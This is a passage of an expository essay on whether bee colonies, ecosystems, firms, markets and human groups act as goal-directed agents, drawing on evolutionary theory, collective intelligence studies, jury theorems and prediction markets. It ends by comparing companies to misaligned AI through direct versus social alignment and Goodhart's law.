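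Gardner and Grafen could not prove any of the links for groups whose members differ and compete. In the helper example, if each helper had three fewer offspring instead of one fewer, the share of helpers would fall by 10 points, even though the group with more helpers would still do better. Someone who looked only at groups would wrongly expect the share to rise by 6 points.

### How much internal competition is too much?

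No real group is completely free of internal competition, and Gardner and Grafen accept groups in which it has a negligible effect. Honeybee colonies come close because, although workers can lay eggs that develop into males, other workers eat most of them, so a worker gains little by laying her own.

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson use a less strict definition, calling a trait a group adaptation if selection between groups dominated its evolution. If helping left an animal with one fewer offspring but eventually spread to nearly every animal, they would call it a group adaptation, even though helpers did worse than their neighbours throughout.

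The two sides also disagree about policing, such as when workers eat eggs laid by other workers. Sober and Wilson think policing can itself be a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen reply that a group has no adaptations of its own until policing is in place, so policing must have evolved for another reason. Clarke gives one such reason in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*. A worker is more closely related to the queen's offspring than to those of her fellow workers, so eating her fellow workers' eggs helps her own genes. Clarke finds both positions consistent and thinks no fact could decide between them, because they rest on different choices about what to call an adaptation.

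The stricter standard is more useful for deciding whether a group has a goal. Under the looser one, a trait can count as the group's own while members are still evolving ways to exploit it, and we can't predict the outcome by asking what would be best for the group.

### Fast deer and fast herds

Even the stricter standard may be too loose. The biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd. Suppose fast deer have three offspring and slow deer one, whatever herd they live in. If one herd is 80 per cent fast and the other 20 per cent, then by Price's equation 9 points of the change in the share of fast deer come from selection between herds, as they did for the helpers. But this happens only because one herd contains more fast deer, not because of anything the herds do as groups.

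Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, point out that Gardner and Grafen's links can therefore hold for the wrong reason. A clonal group of aphids that ignore one another would qualify as a maximising agent, although it has no organisation at all. To separate such cases, they use a regression that predicts each animal's offspring from its own trait and its group's average:

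wᵢⱼ = β₁pᵢⱼ + β₂pᵢ + error.

If we count offspring directly, the helpers have β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 5, so an animal's companions strongly affect how many offspring it has. The deer have β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0. The regression can't separate the two effects if all members of each group are alike, as clones are. In that case, Okasha and Paternotte ask what would happen if we changed some members. If a slow deer placed in a fast herd would have fewer offspring than its companions, the herd did not cause its members' equal success.

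They also show that the ranking of clones above policed groups depends on whether we count only the genetic differences that exist or all those that could exist. Suppose policed groups of four carry two genes, A and B, and AABB groups do better than AAAA or BBBB groups, which do equally well. The successful groups pass on as many copies of A as of B, so neither gene becomes more common, and the fifth link fails. If we count every possible genetic difference, the link holds for policed groups but can fail for clones. Some clones may have more offspring than others, for instance because they receive more help, and a gene that happened to be present only in those clones would spread.

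Okasha and Paternotte prove that, with this second way of counting, the links hold if and only if all members of a group have the same reproductive success. They don't say which way of counting is better. But the second fits the idea of a superorganism more closely, because the links then depend on a group's members sharing a common fate rather than being identical.

### Queens and workers

Gardner and Grafen's model treats all members as interchangeable, which leaves out the division between queens and workers that led Wheeler to think of colonies as organisms. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the model to colonies with one queen and many sterile workers. Since only the queen reproduces, selection within the colony is impossible, and all six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what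 the colony does.

If the workers have any control over what the colony does, selection can act on the genes behind their behaviour only if they are related to the queen. Workers leave no offspring, so their genes reach the next generation only through copies that the queen carries. If they were unrelated to her, a gene that made them build a better nest would be lost when they died. Any relatedness above zero is enough, which helps to explain why queens in many species now mate with several males, although such colonies first evolved from ancestors whose queens mated with only one. Extra mates make the workers less related to each other, but they can also give the queen enough sperm to produce a larger workforce.

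Twyman and Gardner also changed their test of the fourth link by introducing whole colonies of a new type instead of single mutants. For example, a better colony might migrate from elsewhere. They suggest that policed groups would have all six links under this test too.

Few insect societies fit the model exactly. Queens have a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species workers can lay male eggs, and ant colonies often have several queens. Either brings back selection within the colony, and all six links then fail, though policing can make the failure small. Even sterile workers can have different interests from their queen in how many males and females the colony raises.

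Where the links hold, they justify saying that a colony behaves as if it were trying to reproduce, which gives it an objective. This doesn't show that the colony represents anything, so the colony meets only part of List's definition of an agent.

### Forests without rivals

An ecosystem is much further from the ideal because its species compete with and eat one another. Yet the American botanist Frederic Clements argued in *Plant Succession* (1916) that a mature plant community is an organism. After a fire, one set of plants replaces another in a regular order until the vegetation typical of the climate returns, and Clements compared this to an organism's growth. Henry Gleason replied in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926) that each species grows wherever its seeds land and conditions suit it. On this view, a forest is just a place where the ranges of certain trees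 overlap.

If Clements was right, species should appear and disappear together as one walks up a mountain. In the 1950s the ecologist Robert Whittaker counted trees at different elevations in the Great Smoky Mountains and found that most species thinned out gradually, each at its own elevation. Ancient pollen also shows that North American trees spread north at different speeds after the last ice age, forming combinations that no longer exist. Both findings favour Gleason, but neither rules out that living things can stabilise their surroundings. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock proposed that they do so for the whole planet, an idea he called the Gaia hypothesis.

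The biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that bacteria and trees can't plan the climate, and that selection couldn't have achieved the same result. Selection needs competing variants, and the Earth didn't compete with other planets. The same applies to a single forest. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that ecosystems could be units of selection only if there were a population of them with heritable characteristics.

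### Two kinds of daisy

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, answered with an imaginary planet called Daisyworld. It has bare grey ground and two kinds of daisy. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than the ground and white ones reflect more. Both grow fastest at 22.5 °C and not at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C:

growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − local temperature)².

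When the sun is weak, black daisies have an advantage because they are warmer. They spread, and the planet absorbs more heat. As the sun brightens, the black daisies overheat and the white ones take over, which cools the planet. With Watson and Lovelock's values, the equations give the following results.

| Brightness of the sun | Temperature without life | Temperature with daisies | Planet covered by black daisies | Planet covered by white daisies |
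|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 25 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 22 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 20 °C | 10% | 58% |

The planet gets slightly cooler as the sun gets brighter, because the daisies hold their own temperatures fixed rather than the planet's. Black and white daisies can both persist only if they grow equally fast. Black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones, and growth slows equally on either side of the ideal temperature. The black ones must therefore settle 5 degrees above the ideal, at 27.5 °C, and the white ones 5 degrees below it, at 17.5 °C, although neither temperature is set anywhere on the planet.

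Watson and Lovelock then tested whether the system would fail if white clouds formed over the black daisies, making them cool the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones alone still steadied the temperature. By contrast, a thermostat would push the temperature further from its target if its heater were rewired to cool the room. Daisyworld's temperature stays steady because daisies grow more slowly on both sides of their ideal temperature. Whether they warm or cool the planet, their spread eventually moves the temperature far enough from that ideal to slow their own growth.

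Selection among daisies is enough to regulate temperature in Daisyworld, without competition between planets, which answers the objection that regulation would require foresight. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that letting the daisies' colour mutate could extend the range over which they regulate temperature.

But the planet isn't maximising anything on its own behalf. It has no offspring, and it doesn't grow as many daisies as it could. Each kind lives 5 degrees from its ideal temperature, so together they cover 67 per cent of the ground, whereas daisies at the ideal 22.5 °C would cover 70 per cent. The objection about rivals also still partly applies to the real Earth, since no process has weeded out planets whose organisms disturb the climate. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have destroyed much of the methane that kept the Earth warm, and so helped cause a severe ice age more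 than two billion years ago. Watson and Lovelock themselves called the step from Daisyworld to the Earth tenuous.

### An ecosystem with a memory

Selection within species can also organise a community in a subtler way. Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, simulated 400 species that compete for resources and slowly evolve to compete less. Species i sheds competition from species j at a rate proportional to

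xᵢ × xⱼ,

where the x's are the sizes of their populations. A large population of i produces more useful mutations, and a large population of j makes each of them more valuable. So if both species have a population of 10, their competition weakens ten times as fast as it would if one of them had a population of 1.

This is the same as Hebb's rule, a simple model of learning in the brain, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens in proportion to the product of their activity. Species that are common at the same time come to compete less with each other, which makes them more likely to be common together in future. In the model, a species that competes less with one neighbour has to compete more with others, because it still needs food.

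Power and colleagues switched the simulated climate back and forth between two states, each of which favoured a different set of species. They arranged the species in a 20 by 20 grid so that each favoured set formed a recognisable picture, one for "hot" and one for "cold". After the species had evolved, they removed the climate's influence and started the community from various mixtures of species.

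- From random mixtures, the community settled into one of the two pictures, and never into a blend.
- From a small fragment of one picture, it restored the whole.
- From a version in which 80 per cent of a picture had been scrambled, it repaired the damage.
- From a mixture that was 55 per cent "hot" and 45 per cent "cold", it went to "hot".

Neural networks recall stored patterns in the same way. A community could therefore carry information about past climates that no single species has, even though selection acted only on individuals.

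The simulations assume that any two species harm each other equally. Both reviewers of the paper doubted this, and one warned that uneven interactions could produce endless cycles or chaos instead of stable memories. Power and colleagues replied that the link to Hebb's rule doesn't depend on the assumption, but their demonstrations of memory do. When the simulations ran long enough, the memories became so strong that the climate could no longer switch the community between states.

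That last result shows that such learning is far from having a goal. A community that had evolved in one climate kept returning to its old composition after the climate changed, whether or not it suited the new conditions. Like the price in Ana and Ben's betting market, the community stores information from its past, but nothing makes the community use that information for its own benefit.

### Firms are rivals inside an industry

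An industry is more like a forest than a beehive. Its firms compete for customers, which in Price's equation is selection within the group. Friedman relied on this competition to produce profitable firms, but it is also a reason not to treat the industry as a single maximiser. An industry usually earns most when its firms limit production to keep prices high, but any one firm can gain by producing more. Only something like a cartel that punishes such firms could unify an industry the way policing unifies a honeybee colony.

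A single firm is a better candidate, because competition between firms acts on it as a whole. Competition shapes firms better the faster it removes bad ones, but the evidence suggests it often removes them slowly.

In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. Some of this gap is measurement error, and some reflects higher prices rather than better methods. A plant typically keeps about 60 to 80 per cent of its lead after a year, so plants change places, but the gap within the industry persists.

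Selection does have some effect. Less productive plants are more likely to close, and Syverson found smaller productivity gaps among ready-mixed concrete plants where many were close together. Wet concrete can't travel far, so a builder in a remote town may have no alternative to a bad plant.

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested whether large textile firms near Mumbai were missing easy profits. Many plants had tools and yarn lying about and poor records of defects. The researchers gave some plants, chosen at random, five months of free help from a consulting company, which introduced up to 38 standard practices. The others received only a month of diagnosis. Productivity in the first group rose by 17 per cent within a year, which the researchers estimated was worth about $300,000 a year per plant.

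The owners hadn't adopted these practices earlier mainly because they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would pay. More surprisingly, better-run rivals hadn't driven them out. Alchian's mechanism depends on successful firms expanding, and here they often couldn't, because owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family to run a plant. The number of male relatives therefore limited how far a good firm could grow. Tariffs also kept out foreign competitors.

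Large American companies also forgo profit. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), found that most food, drug and general retail chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although customers in some neighbourhoods are much more sensitive to price than those in others. They estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million a year. People in the industry mentioned managers' inertia and a fear of annoying customers as reasons, so uniform prices may preserve some goodwill that the estimate leaves out.

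Competition may not eliminate a chain that charges the same price in every shop, because the lost profit can be small. In the earlier example, an item that costs £2 to make earns most at £6, or at £5 where customers are more sensitive to price. A chain with one shop of each kind would earn £272.50 a day by charging those two prices. The best single price, £5.44, would earn £267, or 2 per cent less. If a rival that set the right price in each shop grew by 8 per cent a year and the chain's growth rate was 2 per cent lower, at 7.84 per cent, the rival would take about 470 years to double its size relative to the chain.

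These findings support Alchian's loafing runners over Friedman's leaves. But Gardner and Grafen stress that a group can have adaptations that are still far from the best possible. The retail chains also show some unity. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that average prices differed between chains roughly as they would if each chain were maximising profit. The chain as a whole therefore seems to respond to its customers, even though its individual shops do not.

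### Which institutions suppress internal competition?

Applying Gardner and Grafen's condition to a firm means asking what spreads inside it. Employees copy whatever gets their colleagues promoted, which may not help the firm succeed. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo after staff had opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not asked for. Managers had set high sales targets, and staff who met them kept their jobs and earned bonuses. Inventing accounts therefore benefited individual employees but harmed the bank as a whole.

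Companies can reduce this problem in two ways that resemble the biological ones. They can standardise, so that every branch follows the same manual and there is little variation to select from, as in a clonal group. They can also tie everyone's rewards to the whole company's results. Some law firms divide profits among partners by seniority alone, so a partner gains nothing by taking a client from a colleague. Okasha and Paternotte's warning also applies to such a firm. If its partners would each win as many cases elsewhere, its success shows only that it hired good lawyers.

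*Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences* (Wilson and Sober, 1994) defends the idea that human groups can be adaptive units. The Hutterites, a Christian community in North America, are perhaps the closest case. They own their property jointly and work without wages. When a colony grows too large, its members prepare a second site and divide themselves into two balanced lists, then draw lots to decide which list will leave. Nobody can gain by favouring the group that leaves or the group that stays, because nobody knows which one they will be in. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, similarly gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Hutterite colonies reproduce by splitting, and they pass their rules on to their daughter colonies. The Hutterites have grown from a few hundred people in the 1870s to around 50,000.

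Most companies and states fall well short of this. Their members compete for money and office, and few of these organisations divide into daughter organisations that inherit their rules. They may still be agents in List and Pettit's sense, because people can organise a group to pursue a goal without selection. The goal then comes from the people and the procedures, and competition gives us little reason to expect the group to serve its own survival or growth.

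People can also leave their group, whereas a sterile worker ant would gain nothing by leaving. Kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel, traditionally paid all members equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to move away, since they could earn more elsewhere. After a financial crisis in the 1980s made equal sharing less attractive, most kibbutzim began to pay some members more than others.

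## How intelligent groups and markets are when measured

A group can act as one unit and still be bad at solving problems. Psychologists have measured how capable groups are with the method they use for individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the single score that accounts for the most differences between people across all the tests. For individuals this score, called general intelligence or g, typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the differences.

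In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar score in groups. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, and each group spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. They then repeated the study with 152 groups of two to five people.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. A single factor, named c, accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between groups in that study and 44 per cent in the second. It also predicted how groups did on a harder task at the end. Its correlation with success was 0.52 for playing draughts against a computer and 0.28 for designing a building. The average IQ of a group's members had a correlation of only 0.18 with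 success at either task.

Groups had a higher c if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and shared speaking turns more equally. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women did better on the emotions test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no clear difference.

The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If n tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor accounts for a share of

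(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With five tasks, this share is 20 per cent even if the tasks are unrelated, and 42 per cent if the correlation between them is 0.28. With fifteen tasks, the correlation would have to be about 0.39 to give 43 per cent. So two tests can produce nearly the same percentage even though one measures a much more general ability than the other.

### Who can find the factor

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 22 studies, which covered 5,279 people working in 1,356 groups, and concluded that groups do have a general ability of the kind Woolley had described. How well a group's members worked together was the best predictor of this factor, followed by their individual skill and the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, reported that collaboration mattered about twice as much as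 skill. But *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same research programme.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found 19 samples that tested for Woolley's collective intelligence factor. All seven attempts by researchers independent of Woolley failed at least partly to reproduce it, while the other 12 succeeded.

Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe one of the failures to find a general factor in group performance in LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017). They gave four tasks to 86 groups that could communicate only by text chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, so a group's result on one task did not predict its result on another. When 91 people did the same tasks alone, however, a general factor appeared. Barlow and Dennis concluded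 that Woolley's factor measures skill at working face to face. That can't be the whole explanation, because Woolley's team had found the factor in 36 groups that used text chat. The choice of tasks may matter as well.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found a general factor, c, in three small studies, but the members' IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. On their account, c mostly reflects the intelligence of the individual members.

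A third criticism is statistical. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They added that some groups may not have tried. Such a group does badly on every task, which creates a correlation between tasks that is unrelated to intelligence. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not support this explanation.

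When Rowe, Hattie and Hester pooled the results for later tasks, c had a correlation of 0.26 with success, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in success between groups. Average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06, but that figure came from just five samples, and three earlier reviews of other research on teams had put the correlation at 0.28. So it is not clear that a group test predicts a team's performance better than testing its members individually would.

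The structure of collective intelligence is also in doubt. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the data better than one. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now prefer a model with three components under the general factor: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

### When two heads are better than one

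How much members' intelligence matters seems to depend on the task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 pairs of students on problems with a single correct answer. Individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective score, far higher than in Woolley's studies. Pairs also did better than their members had done alone.

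| Test | Average member alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 48% | 70% |
| Choosing a product to fit a customer's wishes | 58% | 74% |
| Completing abstract patterns | 69% | 80% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 75% |

In one of the puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If each member of a pair had an independent 48 per cent chance of solving such a puzzle, at least one of them would solve it 73 per cent of the time. The pairs' 70 per cent is close to that, which suggests that the member with the right answer usually convinced the other. The same calculation for geography gives 92 per cent, but the pairs managed only 75. Students who see why the ball costs 5 cents can prove it to their partners, which they can't do when they merely think that New South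 Wales has more people than Victoria.

This comparison is rough because some questions are harder than others for everyone, and on these two tests the pairs were seeing the questions for a second time. Blanchard and colleagues also compared pairs with the average of their members, which is much easier to beat than the better member.

### A hundred and one voters

People can also pool their judgements without discussing them. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty and innocent. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

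With an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the results are as follows.

| Voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

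The theorem also implies that majority voting makes a group much less accurate when each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right 16 per cent of the time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors all see the same body of evidence rather than the crime itself, so misleading evidence misleads all of them at once.

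Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict in 60 per cent of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 75 per cent of the time. A juror is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, as before. A majority of 101 such jurors almost always reads the evidence correctly, so it is right in about 60 per cent of cases, and adding another thousand jurors would not help.

Copying similarly makes crowds less reliable. Suppose voters who are right 55 per cent of the time copy a well-known commentator on one vote in five, and the commentator is no better informed than they are. When the commentator is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, so most of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong too, and even a million voters are no more reliable than the commentator.

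In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, are in tension. In the jury example, the jurors' errors are independent given the evidence. But when the evidence is misleading, each juror is right only 25 per cent of the time, so the competence condition fails. They therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

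### Traders who bid at random

Markets also pool information, and one experiment tested how much of their success depends on the traders. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared business students with computer programs that bid at random. Each buyer had a value for every unit, and each seller had a cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible.

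Some programs bid at random and could bid any amount, even if it meant a loss. Their markets were much less efficient than the students', and efficiency in one fell to about 50 per cent. Other programs also bid at random, but could not pay more for a unit than it was worth to them or sell one for less than it cost. This one restriction raised average efficiency to nearly 99 per cent, about as high as the students achieved.

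To see why, suppose one buyer values an item at £10 and another at £4, and each bids a random amount between zero and that value. The second buyer bids £2 on average, so the first has an 80 per cent chance (1 − 2/10) of bidding more. The item therefore usually goes to the buyer who values it more, even though neither is trying to win. When it goes to the other buyer, the loss is often small, because buyers seldom outbid someone who values the item much more than they do.

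The result supports Hayek's claim that the price system can work well even if each trader understands very little. However, random bidding doesn't reproduce everything that human markets do. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the programs' prices can settle far from the equilibrium price when supply and demand have different shapes from those Gode and Sunder used. The programs' task was also easier than working out what an uncertain asset is worth, because each program was given its own value or cost.

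### The market and the Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. Investors began selling shares in the four main companies that built the shuttle and its rockets. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin's *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003) examines that day's trading. By the end of the day, Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had lost about 12 per cent of its value, while the other three companies had lost about 2 to 3 per cent. More than four months later, a presidential commission found that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed.

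Maloney and Mulherin could not establish how the information reached the market so fast, and found no clear evidence that insiders had sold their shares. This is a single case, and it became famous because the market was right. Traders picking one of the four companies at random would have had a one in four chance of picking Thiokol.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the company told NASA to go ahead. The company had the crucial knowledge but made a worse decision than some of its employees would have made alone.

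Prediction markets allow a fairer test, because researchers can count the failures as well as the successes. In theory, as Beygelzimer and colleagues showed, such a market can do nearly as well as its best trader. In practice the results are good but not exceptional:

- Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) assigned more than 2,400 people at random to markets or to surveys, and had them forecast 261 political events. The markets beat a simple average of the survey answers. But teams of forecasters beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected for underconfidence or overconfidence.
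- Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) studied markets in which scientists bet on whether 103 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The markets were right about 73 per cent of them. Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and simple survey averages had one of 0.56.
- Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets from the end of the 2024 American election campaign. The share that did better than chance was 93 per cent on PredictIt, which limited the size of bets, and 67 per cent on Polymarket, where far more money changed hands. Prices for the same event also differed between exchanges.

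Much of a market's advantage therefore seems to come from combining many opinions, which a good survey can also do. The exchanges in the last study offered different sets of bets, so the gap between them may partly reflect how hard the questions were. Still, larger sums of money did not guarantee better forecasts.

### How honeybees choose a home

Honeybees pool judgements without prices or votes. When a colony splits, about ten thousand bees hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. The biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues worked out how they agree on one:

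1. A scout that finds a possible site returns and performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees its direction and distance. She repeats the dance more times for a better site.
2. Other scouts follow the dance and inspect the site themselves. If it is good, they dance for it too. Each scout dances less after every trip, so support for a site fades unless new scouts keep joining.
3. Scouts from one site butt their heads against bees that are dancing for another and give a short beep. This stop signal makes the dancer more likely to quit.
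4. When some 20 or 30 scouts are at one site at the same time, they return and rouse the swarm to fly there.

Seeley and colleagues (2012) offered swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. Dancers received most of their stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box.

These signals help to break ties. Suppose 30 bees are dancing for one site and 20 for another, and the number who quit on each side depends on how often the two kinds of scout meet. If six quit on each side, 24 and 14 remain, so the leading site goes from having 1.5 times as many dancers to 1.7 times as many. A small lead therefore tends to grow, even if the sites are equally good, and the swarm avoids a deadlock that could leave it in the open for days.

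In an earlier experiment on an island with few natural nest sites, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms one roomy box and four that were too small. The swarms chose the roomy box in four of five trials. Five trials are too few to give a precise success rate, but since most scouts visit only one site, the results show that a swarm can choose the best site even when hardly any of its bees have compared the options.

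The bees also avoid the worst of the copying problem. A scout's dance persuades other scouts to visit a site, but each recruit dances for it only after inspecting it herself. If an early scout overrates a poor site, her recruits will dance for it less than she did, and the error tends to die out.

### Designing an aircraft and playing Go

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a large organisation's advantage over one person depends on whether a task can be split up. Boeing's best passenger aircraft is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. But in 2010, before computers could beat the best Go players, a company the size of Microsoft could have let its strongest player choose the moves and probably could not have played much better than that person could alone.

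An airliner has millions of parts, but the wing and seat designers can work separately once they agree on weights, loads and where the parts join. In Go, the best place for a stone depends on the whole board and on the plan behind the earlier moves, so if ten players each took a section of the board, their plans would interfere with one another.

Most projects involve both kinds of work. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and n people can share the rest equally, the project takes s + (1 − s)/n of the time one person would need. Even an unlimited staff can work at most 20 times as fast as one person if s is 1/20, and at most twice as fast if s is 1/2.

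Arbital also cites a 1999 chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov played against anyone who wanted to vote online. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day to choose each move, with advice from four young players, and Kasparov won after 62 moves.

The game is weaker evidence for Arbital's point than it appears. Kasparov was not a member of the World team, so his victory doesn't show whether the team played better than its best member. He said afterwards he had never put so much effort into a game, which suggests the team played far above the level of its typical voter. Chess analysis can also be divided to some extent. One person can study what happens if Black takes a pawn while another studies a retreat, and the team's members shared such analysis online.

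A crowd can't divide the choice of a plan among its members. If 40 per cent of voters want to attack and the rest split evenly between two ways of defending, the attack wins. On the next move the defenders may unite and undo it. List and Pettit found the same problem in groups that vote on connected questions at different times. The World partly avoided it by following one adviser, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, for much of the game.

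Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often strategically dumber than their smartest employee. The decision to launch *Challenger* fits this description, although no one has measured how common such failures are. The evidence that a group can do better than its best member is clearest when the group does more work than one person has time for, combines facts that different people hold, or averages out independent errors. If a problem needs one insight that is easy to prove once somebody has it, a group tends to do about as well as its best member. If the insight is hard to prove, the group may do worse, because the person who is right can't convince the others.

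### Ability without a goal

None of these measurements shows that a group wants anything. A high c would make a group better at pursuing a goal, but wouldn't give it one. Woolley's groups played draughts because the experimenters asked them to, and would have tried just as hard to lose if told to.

Gode and Sunder's market separates ability from goals even more sharply, because it reached nearly the best possible result with traders that had no aims. If the organiser changed the rules so that the lowest bid won, the random buyers would bid as before, and four times out of five the item would go to the buyer who valued it at £4. If the buyers were people, the one who valued it at £10 could then offer the winner £7 for it, and both would gain. That resale would restore some of the market's efficiency, but it would happen only because the buyers wanted to gain from trading.

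A swarm of bees is a better candidate than a prediction market for having a goal of its own. If rain flooded the leading site before the swarm left, scouts returning from it would dance less, other scouts would stop recruiting for it, and the swarm would probably go elsewhere. Natural selection has also acted on whole swarms, since a colony that moves into a bad tree may not survive the winter. This gives the swarm the objective of finding a good home, which helps explain why its scouts behave as they do. Nothing comparable has shaped prediction markets, however accurate their prices are.

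## What companies and markets can and cannot teach about misaligned AI

Companies can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner, and some have pursued profit at great cost to other people. They are therefore an obvious comparison for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want. But people use the comparison to support three very different conclusions:

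1. Companies are the real danger, so worrying about AI is a distraction.
2. Companies show how hard it is to give a powerful system the right objective, so we should expect similar trouble with AI.
3. Companies are already superintelligent and we have survived them, so AI is safe.

### Are companies the real danger?

Companies have done great harm, but we can't infer from it what an AI system might do. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, which is a good reason to regulate tobacco companies. Stross describes corporations as old, slow AIs, and someone who accepts this description might conclude that we should worry about corporations instead of machines. Arbital calls this use of the comparison "derailing", unless the person making it has already shown that superintelligent AI would be harmless or is too unlikely to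 matter.

Companies build and run the most capable AI systems, so a system that does exactly what its operator wants could still harm everyone else. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation. Markets have the same problem, since a sale can satisfy both buyer and seller while harming a third person.

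In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this bothers Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind, the system is aligned with him and only social alignment has failed. Better engineering would help only in the first case, because in the second Mark doesn't want to change anything.

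Solving direct alignment alone could therefore make a harmful company more effective. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some rules on AI systems themselves, as well as on their operators. They point out that an algorithm is easier to check for bias than many loan officers who each decide case by case. These rules can't cover everything, because Arrow's theorem means that people's preferences may not combine into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system never contradict the preferences that society generally agrees on, such as that saving lives is good.

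### Measures and goals

The second conclusion has better support, because employers and AI developers both often can't measure what they want, so they reward something they can measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

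*Consequences of Misaligned AI* cites work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways this can happen. Suppose a bank wants loyal customers and rewards branches for the number of accounts each customer has.

- *Regressional.* The number reflects luck as well as loyalty. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, a branch that scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in loyalty.
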